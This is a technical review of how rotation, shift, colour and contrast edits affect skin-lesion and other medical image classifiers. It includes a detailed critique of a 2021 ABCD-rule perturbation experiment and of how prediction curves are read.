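A convolutional network slides the same small pattern detectors over the whole image, so if the lesion moves, the detectors' responses move with it, and in principle nothing else changes. This stops being true when the network downsamples, meaning it thins out the grid of responses to reduce computation.

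A common way to downsample is to divide the responses into pairs and keep the larger of each. Suppose a row of responses is 2, 7, 7, 1, 0, 0. The pairs are (2, 7), (7, 1) and (0, 0), so the network keeps 7, 7 and 0. If the image moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes 0, 2, 7, 7, 1, 0, and the network keeps 2, 7 and 1. The total of the kept values drops from 14 to 10, although the lesion looks the same. Anti-aliasing smooths the responses before downsampling, which makes the kept values depend less on where the pairs begin.

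Many networks halve an image's resolution five times, reducing 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7 cells. A shift then lines up with the grid only if it is a multiple of 32 pixels. A tester can look for the effect of this by shifting the image one pixel at a time. Each step requires filling in less than half a percent of the image, so output that rises and falls at regular intervals points to downsampling. With a black-box classifier, the interval may not be 32 pixels, because the software may resize the image before the network receives it.

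Rotating an image can change a classifier's output because a detector for horizontal streaks does not respond to vertical ones. The network has to learn the same streak separately for each direction, and how well it does so depends on the training images. Shifting the image can also change the output, because photographers usually put the lesion in the middle of the frame and the network has seen few lesions near the edge. Developers try to make up for these gaps with augmentation, adding randomly rotated, shifted and recoloured copies of the images to the training set.

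Augmentation makes a network less sensitive to orientation but doesn't eliminate the sensitivity. Milczarski and Borowski also tested networks that detect a blue-white veil, a hazy bluish area that suggests melanoma. They counted a lesion as positive if the network found the veil in any of the eight versions of its image. For one type of network, this raised the share of veils found from 77.8% to 89.4%, while false alarms rose from 3.4% to 5.0%. After training on all eight versions of every image, the same procedure raised the share of veils found only from 76.7% to 82.7%. The procedure can find more veils only if the network classifies some versions differently, so the drop in the gain from 11.6 to 6.0 percentage points suggests that this training removed perhaps half of the disagreement. The gain fell less for two other types of network, from 15.0 to 12.2 points and from 11.7 to 7.8. These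 figures are rough because the collection contains only 200 images.

### The colour of the lesion and the colour of the light

Whether colour should affect the prediction depends on what the tester recolours. Recolouring only the lesion should change the prediction, but recolouring the whole photograph, as a different lamp or camera setting would, should not.

A simple model of a colour cast multiplies the red, green and blue values of every pixel by fixed factors:

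(R, G, B) → (aR, bG, cB)

If skin has the RGB values (220, 170, 150) and a lesion has (110, 68, 45), warmer light with a = 1.1, b = 1 and c = 0.8 changes them to (242, 170, 120) and (121, 68, 36). The lesion still has 50% of the skin's red, 40% of its green and 30% of its blue. A brown tint inside the lesion mask would change these ratios. A classifier that compares the lesion with the surrounding skin should therefore respond to the tint and barely respond to the warmer light. If a classifier responds equally to both, it is probably relying on absolute colour values, which depend on the equipment.

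Only mild colour casts are irrelevant. Stored pixel values cannot exceed 255, so a strong cast clips the brightest areas and changes the ratios. A strong blue cast can also make a grey area look blue-grey, which is one of the six colours in the ABCD rule.

Changing the colour cast is an especially useful test for classifiers trained on HAM10000, because a network could learn to associate one camera's typical colours with nevi. A tester can calculate the average skin colour outside the lesion masks for each image source, shift the colours of a melanoma image from one source until its skin matches the other source's average, and see whether the predicted probability of melanoma drops.

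Brightness edits preserve the ratios between pixel values because they multiply all three channels by the same factor, but contrast and gamma edits change those ratios. Increasing the contrast moves all values away from the average m, so that p′ = m + k(p − m). With m = 150 and k = 1.5, the green value of the skin in the example rises from 170 to 180, while that of the lesion falls from 68 to 27. The lesion now has 15% of the skin's green instead of 40%, and its edge is steeper. Gamma correction, p′ = 255(p/255)^γ, reduces the ratio from 40% to 25% when γ = 1.5. Both edits change the lesion's colour and boundary, so a change in the prediction is not clearly an error.

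Islam, Li and Glocker (2023), in *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, varied gamma, contrast, brightness, sharpness and blur at six levels of severity, on chest X-rays and on 52,710 skin lesion images from five sources. They did not test rotation or shift. The AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, usually changed very little. At a fixed decision threshold, however, the share of diseased cases that the classifier caught and the share of healthy cases that it wrongly flagged both changed.

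The two results are consistent because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If darkening the images raises every score by 0.5 logits, the order stays the same and so does the AUROC. But a lesion's predicted probability of 0.40 would rise to 0.52 and cross a threshold of 0.5. An evaluation that reports only AUROC would miss this change, but a prediction curve for a single image would show it.

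Islam and colleagues also found that transformers, a newer type of network that divides the image into patches, kept steadier rates than convolutional networks did. One transformer lost much of this advantage when it was not first trained on a large collection of everyday photographs, so architecture alone is a poor predictor of how a classifier will behave. Adding gamma, contrast and brightness changes to the training images also helped, mostly for a convolutional network and against those same changes.

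### Tests on skin lesion classifiers in 2020 and 2021

The main evidence on how rotation affects skin lesion classifiers is five or six years old and concerns the convolutional networks of that time. In the most detailed study, *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers that told melanomas from nevi about as well as dermatologists did. They rotated the test images, flipped them horizontally, and changed their brightness and contrast. Their main classifier averaged the outputs of five networks, which should already have smoothed out some of the variation.

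The median change in predicted melanoma probability was 0.014. But for 6.5% to 22% of lesions, depending on the test collection, different versions of the same image received different classes, so at least one version was misclassified.

A large share of lesions can flip even when the median change in probability is small, for two reasons. First, a lesion close to the threshold needs only a small change to flip. Young and colleagues chose thresholds that made the classifier as sensitive as dermatologists, which meant a threshold of 0.209 on a collection of 101 lesions photographed for remote diagnosis. A lesion with a probability of 0.200 would flip with a rise of only 0.010, less than the median change. Second, a lesion counted as inconsistent if any of its versions crossed the threshold. If each of 20 versions had an independent 1% chance of crossing, 18% of lesions would cross at least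 once. Real versions are not independent, but the share of flips will still rise with the number of versions tried. Two studies can be compared on their share of flips only if they tried similar sets of edits.

In the collection for remote diagnosis, the artificial edits changed the classifier's output for 16 of the 101 lesions (16%). The collection also had repeated photographs from the same visit for 79 lesions, and the classifier's outputs were inconsistent for 24 of these (30%). Taking another photograph therefore changed the output at least as often as a series of rotations and brightness changes did.

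Repeated photographs give a natural baseline for judging a rotation curve. If rotating an image changes the output less than taking a second photograph typically does, rotation adds little to the inconsistency a clinic already has. The baseline is generous, however, because repeated photographs can differ in viewing angle and magnification and may show different details. It also doesn't establish how much inconsistency is acceptable, so a classifier that gives erratic answers to repeated photographs could pass the rotation test and still be unfit for use.

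Training had included rotation, brightness and contrast changes, so the result surprised Young and colleagues. They suggest the cause may be that an image can be transformed in unlimited ways, and any training set can include only some of them. Individual lesions often flipped under several unrelated edits, which suggests that many flips occurred because the lesion was near the threshold rather than because the classifier was sensitive to one particular edit.

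They also tried test-time augmentation, in which the classifier runs on several transformed versions of an image and averages the results. This did not improve the AUROC, which depends on how lesions rank against each other. Averaging mainly steadies the score of each lesion, and changes of around 0.014 rarely alter that ranking. Averaging could still reduce flips, but finding out would require counting them.

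Maron, Haggenmüller and colleagues, in *Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions* (2021), tested three types of convolutional network on two sets of dermoscopic images with several pictures per lesion. One set contained artificial changes such as rotation and zoom, and the other contained repeated photographs. All three types gave unstable predictions on both sets. The researchers then tried more augmentation during training, test-time augmentation and anti-aliasing. Each reduced the instability to some degree without harming accuracy, but the improvement was only minor for the repeated photographs. A likely explanation is that repeated photographs also differ in focus, lighting and the pressure of the instrument on the skin, which rotating and zooming an image does not reproduce. Stable predictions under rotation are therefore weak evidence that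 a classifier will be stable in a clinic.

Later that year, *A benchmark for neural network robustness in skin cancer classification* (Maron, Schlager and colleagues) introduced a public test set of 194 melanomas and 125 nevi, all confirmed by biopsy. One altered version has lower-quality images, and another has small changes to measure how stable predictions are. The researchers kept the diagnoses secret so that developers could not tune their classifiers to the test. All four networks they tested were sensitive to both kinds of change.

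Colour casts received less attention. Xinyi Du-Harpur and colleagues examined them in *Clinically Relevant Vulnerabilities of Deep Machine Learning Systems for Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, a letter published in a dermatology journal online in 2020 and in print in 2021. According to Healio's *Researchers find flaws in convolutional neural networks for melanoma diagnosis*, they changed an image's colour balance or rotation until the classifier got it wrong, and found similar weaknesses after retraining the classifier on different data. They call these changes adversarial attacks, meaning edits chosen because they mislead the classifier. Such attacks show that a colour cast can cause errors, but not how often ordinary casts do. They also found that accuracy differed between photographs from an iPhone, a Samsung device and a digital camera, which better indicates everyday effects. They attribute the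 difference partly to colour balance, though the devices also differ in other ways, such as sharpness.

### When orientation carries meaning

Treating rotation as irrelevant is reasonable for a mole but not for every medical image. Radiographers usually take chest X-rays with the patient upright, so fluid around the lungs collects at the bottom of the chest, and its position is part of the evidence. A few degrees of tilt should not change a diagnosis, since patients do not always stand straight. A half turn, however, puts the fluid where gravity would not allow it. No radiologist would read that image as it is, and there is no correct answer to compare the classifier's output with.

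*MedProbCLIP* (2026) describes a system that matches chest X-rays with written reports and compares it with several others. All of them performed worse as the images were rotated further. This is a weakness at small angles, but at large angles it may only show that the systems have learned the usual orientation of a chest X-ray.

In radiology, "rotation" also refers to how far the patient's body was twisted to one side when the image was taken. *CXReasonAgent* (2026) measures this from the distances between the inner end of each collarbone and the line of the spine. Rotating the finished image does not change these distances, so it cannot simulate a twisted patient. A test report for X-rays should state which kind of rotation was tested.

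Mirroring is also a problem, because the heart normally lies on the left. Milczarski and Borowski treat mirroring as harmless for chest X-rays and report its effect on three images and three networks. The predicted class changed in three of the nine combinations. For one patient with COVID-19, the probability of that diagnosis dropped from 0.813 to 0.007. The change is an error in the sense that mirroring does not alter the infection. But a mirrored chest looks like that of a person with situs inversus, a rare condition in which the organs lie on the opposite side, and the training data for a network trained on ordinary chests include hardly any such images.

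In some tasks the output should change when the image is turned. *Your other Left!* (Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues, 2025) tested four multimodal models, which take images and text and answer in text, on randomly rotated and flipped slices from abdominal CT scans. The questions asked, for example, whether the liver was to the right of the stomach in the picture. All four models scored about 50%, which is chance. 76% of GPT-4o's left and right answers matched normal anatomy, so it mostly gave the textbook answer whichever way the slice was turned. Its accuracy rose to over 85% when the questions referred to letters placed on the organs instead of naming them, so it was able to compare positions in the image.

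GPT-4o is an old model by now, but the experiment illustrates a general weakness of the control. A classifier that ignores the image gives the same output at every angle, so its rotation curve is flat. A flat curve is therefore evidence of robustness only if the classifier's output also changes when a relevant feature does.

### Multimodal models

General multimodal models pose difficulties that a dedicated skin classifier does not. They usually answer in text without giving a probability, so a tester can often see only whether the answer changed. Their training images are also mostly upright. *RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models could tell how far everyday photographs had been rotated. GPT-4o was right for 99% of upright images and 93% of upside-down ones, but for only 69% of those rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise and 19% of those rotated 270 degrees. Newer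 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also could not reliably tell the two sideways orientations apart.

Such failures can be specific to one direction. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) reports how well commercial models read eye-test charts on which all the symbols point the same way. Every model did well when the symbols pointed right. In its fast mode, Gemini scored 11% when they pointed left, 1.4% when they pointed down and 0% when they pointed up. Claude failed on symbols pointing up but, in the same mode, correctly read all of those pointing down. Reading a direction is a different task from diagnosing a lesion, but these results suggest that testing only one or two angles and interpolating between them could miss failures.

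Large medical imaging benchmarks often combine rotation with other changes. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied 40 kinds of perturbation, including rotation, shift and brightness, to images from eight types of examination in *MedFM-Robust*. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 67.0% of medical questions correctly on clean images, but its accuracy fell by 36.1 percentage points on altered ones, compared with 3.1 points for the medical model MedGemma. These averages also include noise, blur and compression, so they don't show how much rotation contributed.

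Cui and colleagues matched the severity of different perturbations using SSIM, an index that compares two images position by position. This makes rotation hard to compare with the rest, because perturbations with equal SSIM can do different amounts of damage to diagnostic information. Blur has to destroy a lot of detail before SSIM drops far, while a small rotation can lower it considerably just by moving fine texture out of line, even though all the medical information is still there.

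In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) looked at individual answers. On science questions, slight changes in exposure altered 9.6% of GPT-5.5's answers, 21.7% of Claude Opus 4.8's, and 47.6% and 62.4% of those from two small open models. On medical questions, they found small rotations that changed the two open models' answers, but they selected the images for this purpose, so there is no comparable rate.

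Their analysis suggests how an almost invisible change to an image can alter a long written answer. The two small models usually produced the same text for both versions of an image until they reached a word where two continuations were almost equally probable. The texts diverged there, and the rest of each answer followed from the word chosen. At 93% of the points where the texts diverged, the probabilities of the two most likely continuations differed by less than 0.3, compared with 12% of other points. The classification of a lesion near the decision threshold is similarly sensitive to small changes, but a long answer contains many such points. A model that reasons at length before answering can therefore change its answer even if its final answer seems confident.

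The order in which a model receives a scan's slices should not affect its answer either. Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, using brain scans from 90 patients with one of two kinds of tumour. Each patient had a T2 MRI scan and a T1CE MRI scan, which uses a contrast agent. The models could choose either tumour or answer "unsure". The table shows how often reversing the slices changed the answer.

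| Model | Accuracy, T1CE | Changed answers, T1CE | Accuracy, T2 | Changed answers, T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 11.1% | 63.3% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.2% | 5.6% | 52.2% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.0% | 7.8% | 45.6% | 16.7% |
| MedGemma-27B | 63.6% | 23.9% | 47.8% | 48.9% |

Every model changed its answer about twice as often, or more, on the type of scan where it was less accurate. This would be expected if the changes come mainly from cases where the model has little evidence for its answer. Medical training did not prevent the changes, since MedGemma was the least stable of the four models. A different version of MedGemma was the most stable model on the medical questions of Cui and colleagues, so stability under one set of changes is a poor guide to stability under another.

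Khoramfar and colleagues then kept the images unchanged and swapped the order of the two tumours in the question. MedGemma changed its answer for 59.1% of patients on T1CE scans and 67.8% on T2 scans, more often than when the slices were reversed. GPT-5.4 changed its answer for 5.6% and 11.1%, respectively. The wording of the question is therefore another irrelevant dimension that can change a multimodal model's answer. To measure the effect of rotation, a tester has to keep the wording fixed, and should measure the whole curve again with the tumours in the other order before attributing a changed answer to the image.

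## The 2021 experiment on four lesions

Stieler and colleagues tested all four kinds of edit on one classifier and published the prediction curves for four lesions. The classifier labelled two of them correctly with high confidence and narrowly misclassified the other two. The researchers judged that the colour edits changed the output as predicted on all four lesions, while the boundary edits did so in four of eight tests. Rotation and shift, which should have had no effect, passed only three of eight tests.

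### The classifier

The classifier was a MobileNet, a small convolutional network designed for mobile devices. Stieler and colleagues took a copy pretrained on other images and trained it further on the nevi and melanomas in HAM10000, leaving out the other five kinds of lesion. They used 80% of the images for training and 20% for testing. *The Role of Active Learning in Developing Trustworthy AI* (Stieler, 2024), a dissertation that retells and extends the study, describes a split that kept all images of the same lesion together in either the training set or the test set.

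The published test results were:

| Class | Test images | Correctly classified | "False positives" | Published F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevus | 1,354 | 1,150 | 203 | 0.91 |
| Melanoma | 216 | 144 | 72 | 0.57 |
| Both | 1,561 | 1,294 | 275 | 0.74 (average) |

The two classes add up to 1,570 images, not 1,561. The network classified 82% of them correctly, whereas a program that always answered "nevus" would have scored 86%. The network had still learned something, since it correctly classified 67% of the melanomas and 85% of the nevi, an average of 76%, compared with 50% for the program. But 204 of the 348 images it called melanoma were nevi.

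The column of false positives can't mean what its label suggests. A false positive for nevus is a melanoma that the network called a nevus, and there were only 72 of those. The column seems to count the misclassified images of each class instead, with one nevus missing. The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms in one number:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of correctly identified cases of a class, FP the number of false alarms, and FN the number of missed cases. The counts above give F1 scores of 0.89 for nevi and 0.51 for melanomas, so both published scores are slightly too high. A classifier in *SketchXplain* (2026), trained on a different selection of HAM10000 images, reached 85.8% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.71 on melanoma classification.

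Stieler and colleagues acknowledge that the network could be better. They chose not to tune it because they didn't want to influence the output of their test. They also did no augmentation, according to their slides for a June 2021 workshop, so the network lacked the training that usually makes classifiers less sensitive to rotation and shift. A perturbation test can legitimately examine a weak classifier, but this one was more likely than most to fail the controls, and its failures are weak evidence of how a well-trained classifier would do.

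### The three hypotheses

The predictions concern the probability that the network gives to the lesion's true class. For a nevus, Stieler and colleagues wrote them as follows.

| Hypothesis | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ | x ∼d₊ x′ ⇒ y > ŷ | Changing a relevant dimension towards melanoma lowers the nevus probability. |
| B₁ | x ∼d₋ x′ ⇒ y < ŷ | Changing a relevant dimension towards nevus raises the nevus probability. |
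| C₁ | x ∼d′ x′ ⇒ f(x) = f(x′) | Changing an irrelevant dimension leaves the nevus probability as it was. |

Here x is the original image and x′ an edited one, and the sign ∼ with its subscript shows which kind of edit connects them. The output for the original is y, and ŷ is the average output over n edited images:

ŷ = (1/n) Σ f(x′ᵢ)

Each hypothesis has a counterpart with the subscript 0. A₀ holds if the nevus probability rises or stays the same, B₀ if it falls or stays the same, and C₀ if irrelevant edits have "significant effects". For a melanoma the predictions are reversed: edits towards melanoma should raise the melanoma probability, and edits towards nevus should lower it. (On one of the workshop slides, the predictions for boundary and colour are the other way round, so that an even colour lowers the nevus probability. This contradicts the paper and is probably a slip.)

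A₁ and B₁ compare averages, so a curve can rise and fall and still satisfy them. C₁ is much stricter because it requires exactly the same output for every edited image, which hardly any network would produce. A change too small to count as significant satisfies neither C₁ nor C₀, and the researchers did not set a threshold for significance or run a statistical test.

The number of images behind each average is also uncertain. The paper appears to describe 50 edited images in each direction, or 400 per lesion across the four dimensions. Stieler later described "a total of" 50 images across both directions, which would make 200 per lesion.

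### What happened to the four lesions

The next table lists Stieler and colleagues' verdicts. The number after each lesion is the probability the network assigned to the lesion's true class before any editing.

| Lesion | Boundary, towards nevus | Boundary, towards melanoma | Colour, towards nevus | Colour, towards melanoma | Rotation | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1, nevus, 0.966 | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
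| Sample 2, melanoma, 0.972 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Sample 3, nevus, 0.498 | fail | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Sample 4, melanoma, 0.460 | fail | fail | pass | pass | fail | fail |

Sample 1 is a nevus that the network classified correctly. Patches of brown lowered its nevus probability, as predicted, and an even tint did not change it. Softening and sharpening the edge both lowered the probability, although sharpening should have raised it. The ABCD rule treats an abrupt edge as a sign of melanoma, so a test based on it would have reversed both edge predictions, and the result for softening would have been the wrong one instead. The network may have responded to signs of editing along the rim, which both versions have, rather than to the sharpness of the edge.

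The average nevus probability for Sample 1 was 0.931 under rotation, a drop of 0.035, and 0.959 under shift, a drop of 0.007. Individual images deviated more, but Stieler and colleagues judged that the output stayed high throughout and accepted C₁ for both perturbations.

Sample 2, the melanoma from the beginning of this report, came closest to the ideal result. Its melanoma probability fell when the edits made its boundary or colour more like a nevus, and it also passed both tests in the other direction. Rotation hardly changed the probability, which averaged 0.971. Shifting the image lowered the average to 0.907, a drop of 0.065, which the researchers counted as a failure. They don't report the longest shift, so the drop might be a reasonable response to images that cut off part of the lesion.

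The network narrowly misclassified Sample 3, a nevus, giving it a melanoma probability of 0.502. Evening out the colour raised the nevus probability, which would have corrected the mistake. Brown patches both raised and lowered it. Stieler and colleagues passed this half of the curve because the average, 0.318, was well below the starting value. The output varied widely under rotation and shift.

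Sample 4 is a melanoma that the network classified as a nevus with a probability of 0.540. An even colour lowered the melanoma probability further, as did both boundary edits. Patches again scattered the results, which averaged 0.688. Rotation and shift produced no clear pattern here either. The researchers suggest that the erratic results for Samples 3 and 4 may be connected to the network's weak performance on them. They consider the test useful in such cases because it reveals that the network isn't robust.

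*Explainable Artificial Intelligence on Medical Images* (da Silva, Arrais and colleagues, 2023), a later survey, omits much of this detail. It reports that the correctly classified lesions supported A and C but not B. In the 2021 experiment, B failed in only one of four tests on those lesions, the boundary of Sample 1, and C failed for the shift of Sample 2. The survey also reverses C, stating it as the hypothesis that the model depends on irrelevant changes. A reader of the survey would conclude that the network relied on rotation and shift when it was right and ignored them when it was wrong, which is the opposite of what the 2021 paper reports.

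### Problems with the verdicts

Two conclusions don't follow from the hypotheses as written. Sample 1's output stayed constant under an even tint, which fits B₀, the hypothesis that the probability falls or stays the same, yet Stieler and colleagues accepted B₁. For Sample 4, they rejected both boundary hypotheses because the melanoma probability fell for edits in both directions. But they had predicted a fall for edits towards nevus, so they should have accepted one of the two.

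The first of these decisions is understandable. A nevus probability of 0.966 can rise by at most 0.034, so even a network that uses colour correctly could raise it only slightly. The researchers made a similar allowance for Sample 2, predicting that the melanoma probability should "increase or remain constant" under edits towards melanoma. That is sensible for a lesion that starts at 0.972, but it is weaker than the hypothesis, and a classifier that ignored the feature would also satisfy it. For the two lesions classified with high confidence, only the edits that should lower the probability properly test the hypothesis.

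The researchers stated no tolerance for rotation or shift. An average change of 0.035 passed and one of 0.065 failed, so any limit between those two values would give the same four verdicts on Samples 1 and 2. With a limit of 0.03, the rotation of Sample 1 would have failed, and with a limit of 0.07, all four tests would have passed. For Samples 3 and 4, the researchers gave no averages and rejected C₁ because of the scatter. That was reasonable, since rises and falls around 0.5 can cancel out and leave an average close to the starting value. But it means they used the average to judge the confident lesions and the scatter to judge the uncertain ones.

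Even for a lesion that the classifier scored confidently, the average does not show how individual scores changed. A drop of 0.065 over 100 images could mean that every image lost 0.065, which would not matter much in a clinic. It could also mean that 93 images stayed at 0.972 and seven fell to about 0.04, in which case the classifier would have missed melanoma in all seven.

The irrelevant dimensions, such as rotation and shift, are meant to provide a comparison with the relevant ones, but the paper doesn't report averages for both kinds on any lesion. For Samples 1 and 2, it gives averages for rotation and shift but not for boundary and colour. For Samples 3 and 4, it gives averages only for brown patches. Readers therefore have to compare the scatter plots by eye to judge whether colour mattered more than rotation.

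The averages for the misclassified lesions also have the wrong baseline. The plots show the probability of the true class, but the researchers subtracted the probability of the predicted class. For Sample 4 they compared an average melanoma probability of 0.688 with 0.540, the probability of nevus, and reported a rise of 0.148. The melanoma probability started at 0.460, so the rise was 0.228. For Sample 3 the same mistake only changed the drop from 0.180 to 0.184, because both classes started near one half. Neither correction changes a verdict, though the one for Sample 4 shows a stronger response to colour.

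A larger problem is that Stieler and colleagues selected lesions for which at least one dimension caused a marked flip. This is a good way to find illustrations, but it rules out any estimate of how often the classifier responds to an edit. The change needed for a flip also varied widely between lesions. Sample 2's melanoma probability had to fall by more than 0.47, while a change of just over 0.002 was enough for Sample 3. Nearly any edit, including a slight rotation, could have flipped the two uncertain lesions, so their failures on the irrelevant dimensions are partly a result of the selection.

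### LIME without the linear model

Stieler and colleagues present their method as a version of LIME in which edits based on the ABCD rule replace the greying-out of patches. In LIME, however, the explanation consists of the weights of a fitted model g. Ribeiro and colleagues write the fitting step as

ξ(x) = argmin [ Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g) ]

The sum measures how badly g imitates the classifier f on the altered copies z. The factor πₓ(z) is largest for copies close to the original, and Ω(g) penalizes complexity.

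The 2021 paper refers to this step but reports only the classifier's raw outputs, with no fitted model. The results are easier to trust in one respect, because readers see what the classifier did rather than an approximation of it. But there is no common scale for ranking the features. LIME can compare patches because it hides many of them at once in different combinations, which lets the fit separate their contributions. When each image has only one altered feature, a fit can produce at most a separate line for each dimension.

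Stieler added a formula for such a fit in the dissertation:

ξ_D(x) = argmin [ Σ δ · (f(x′) − g(x′))² + Ω(g) ]

D is the dimension and δ is the perturbation strength, which ranges from −1 to 1 and replaces LIME's weight here. Taken literally, this substitution doesn't work because images with negative δ get negative weights, so a worse fit on them lowers the total that the procedure is minimizing. Using the absolute value of δ would fix that, but it would give the strongest edits the most weight, whereas LIME gives the most weight to the mildest. The dissertation says that linear explanations were generated but lists no slopes.

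A straight line would have been a poor summary of some of these curves. The boundary curve of Sample 1 fell on both sides of the original. If the two falls were about equal, the best-fitting line would be nearly flat, and boundary would seem to have no influence. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a linear explanation may be unfaithful if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the image, and they recommend checking how well g fits the altered copies.

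### Results for the whole test set

The dissertation also applies the edits to every image in the test set, so these results don't depend on hand-picked lesions. Stieler pooled the outputs for each class and dimension and plotted them as density maps, which are darker where there are more outputs. Most outputs stayed high when the edits were mild.

Colour again gave the clearest result. Strong colour edits towards melanoma lowered the predicted probability of nevus for nevi, and strong edits towards nevus lowered the predicted probability of melanoma for melanomas. Stieler accepted all four colour hypotheses, although these decreases support only two of them. The other two predict an increase, which would be hard to see when most of the probabilities start close to 1.

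For nevi, the outputs stayed high when the boundary was edited in either direction. Stieler concluded from this that edits towards nevus raise the nevus probability, but outputs that stay high are not evidence of a rise. The dissertation also concludes, more cautiously, that the boundary does not seem crucial for recognising a nevus. This fits the small weight that the ABCD rule gives to the border, but it would also fit a network that had learned nothing about borders.

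For rotation and shift, the maps showed a steady band of high outputs, and Stieler accepted C₁ for the test set as a whole. The erratic curves of Samples 3 and 4 would then be exceptions, and Stieler attributes the remaining fluctuations to borderline lesions. That is plausible, but a density map can't confirm it because it doesn't show how individual lesions change. If rotation moved half of the lesions from 0.6 to 0.8 and the other half from 0.8 to 0.6, the map would look the same before and after, although every lesion had changed by 0.2. To rule this out, Stieler would have needed to report the change for each lesion or the share that flipped.

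### What the researchers left open

Stieler and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested a single trained model, and another architecture or training set could give different results. They also changed one dimension at a time, so they could not tell whether features interact. For example, a network might respond to uneven colour only when the edge is also blurred.

*LIMEcraft* (2021), which describes a tool for selecting and editing parts of an image by hand, includes a small experiment with combined edits. On one nevus, changing the skin colour, the lesion's shape and its rotation together changed the prediction substantially. Changing the lesion's colour alone turned a nevus prediction of 54.79% into a prediction of benign keratosis, another harmless growth, at 99.80%. The experiment adopts Stieler and colleagues' assumption that rotation and shift should not change the prediction.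 This is a standard for judging classifiers rather than a finding about them, and the 2021 network failed it in five of eight tests.

The experiment's most important limit is that it made no comparison with the lesions' true ABCD scores, so nobody can tell whether a weak response to an edit is an error. *SketchXplain* also had no ABCD labels for HAM10000 and estimated them with simple image-processing rules, which can't replace a dermatologist's score.

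Stieler notes that the edits need a lesion mask, which clinics often don't have. An expert would have to draw the mask, or a program would have to produce it and might get it wrong. Stieler also suggests showing physicians a bar chart of the features instead of the scatter plots.

The 2021 paper proposes explaining a classifier's prediction in a sentence. In its example, a dermatologist diagnoses a nevus, the classifier predicts a melanoma, and both the dermatologist and the patient want to know why. The system would answer that the classifier becomes less confident in its prediction if the lesion's colour is "harmonized". The dermatologist then notices an irregularity of colour in the photograph that is not visible on the skin, and concludes that it misled the classifier.

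The sentence fairly describes how the output changed, but the physician's conclusion goes further. The tint also fades the lesion's structures, and the classifier may have responded to that. The example assumes that the dermatologist is right. If the lesion were a melanoma, the same sentence could lead the physician to dismiss a correct warning. The closest real case is Sample 3, a nevus that the network classified as a melanoma until its colour was made more even. Rotating or shifting that photograph also changed the output, so a physician who heard only about the colour would not know how unstable the prediction was.

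## Reading one prediction curve

Stieler and colleagues judged most of their curves by eye and decided case by case how much movement counted as a response. Statisticians draw very similar curves for models of tabular data, and several of the mistakes they warn about also apply to images.

### A relative of the ICE plot

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, introduced the individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot. It starts from a table in which each row is a case, such as a patient, and each column is a feature, such as age. A program takes one row, replaces the value in one column with a series of other values, and records the model's prediction for each:

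fᵢ(s) = f(s, cᵢ)

Here s is the value of the feature, and cᵢ is everything else about case i, which stays the same. For a medical image, s is the perturbation strength and cᵢ is everything the edit should leave unchanged. A prediction curve is therefore an ICE curve made by changing the feature with an editing program instead of replacing a number in a table.

The same curves give three further plots.

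| Plot | What it shows | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Centred ICE | fᵢ(s) − fᵢ(0), the change from a fixed point | comparing cases that start at different predictions |
| Derivative ICE | the slope of fᵢ(s) | finding where the output changes fastest |
| Partial dependence | (1/N) Σ fᵢ(s), the average of N curves | summarising the typical response |

Goldstein's team usually centred their curves at the lowest or highest value of the feature. For images, centring the curve at strength 0, the original image, is better because it is the only point that comes from a real photograph.

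An average curve can be flat even when every individual curve is steep. Suppose that, as a boundary edit gets stronger, the predicted melanoma probability rises from 0.30 through 0.50 to 0.70 for one lesion and falls from 0.70 through 0.50 to 0.30 for another. The average is 0.50 at every strength, although the classifier responded strongly to both edits. Goldstein and colleagues found this pattern in a model trained on 156 patients from a depression trial. On average, the model predicted the same outcome for cognitive therapy and the drug paroxetine. For individual patients, the two predictions differed by up to 3 points in either direction on a depression scale, which the researchers consider highly clinically significant. The model generally predicted better outcomes with therapy for married patients and with paroxetine for unmarried ones.

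Averaging prediction curves is even riskier for edited images than for tabular data. An age of 50 is the same value for every patient, but perturbation strength is measured from each lesion's own starting point. Evening out the colour at full strength changes a six-coloured lesion far more than one with two similar browns. A tester should therefore look at the individual curves before plotting their average.

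### Probabilities and logits

The same change in logit can produce a large or small change in probability, depending on the lesion's starting probability. If an edit lowers the logit by 0.5, a probability of 0.972 drops to 0.955, but a probability of 0.540 drops to 0.416 and the predicted class flips. For small changes, the change in probability is roughly p(1 − p) times the change in logit. This factor is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.027 at 0.972, so a small change in logit changes the probability about nine times as much at 0.5 as at 0.972.

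Converting the published averages from the 2021 experiment to logits changes the interpretation of its conclusions. The probabilities in the table are for each lesion's true class.

| Edit | Original | Average after editing | Change in probability | Change in logits | Verdict in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, Sample 1 | 0.966 | 0.931 | −0.035 | −0.74 | no effect |
| Shift, Sample 1 | 0.966 | 0.959 | −0.007 | −0.19 | no effect |
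| Rotation, Sample 2 | 0.972 | 0.971 | −0.001 | −0.04 | no effect |
| Shift, Sample 2 | 0.972 | 0.907 | −0.065 | −1.27 | effect |
| Brown patches, Sample 3 | 0.498 | 0.318 | −0.180 | −0.75 | effect |
| Brown patches, Sample 4 | 0.460 | 0.688 | +0.228 | +0.95 | effect |

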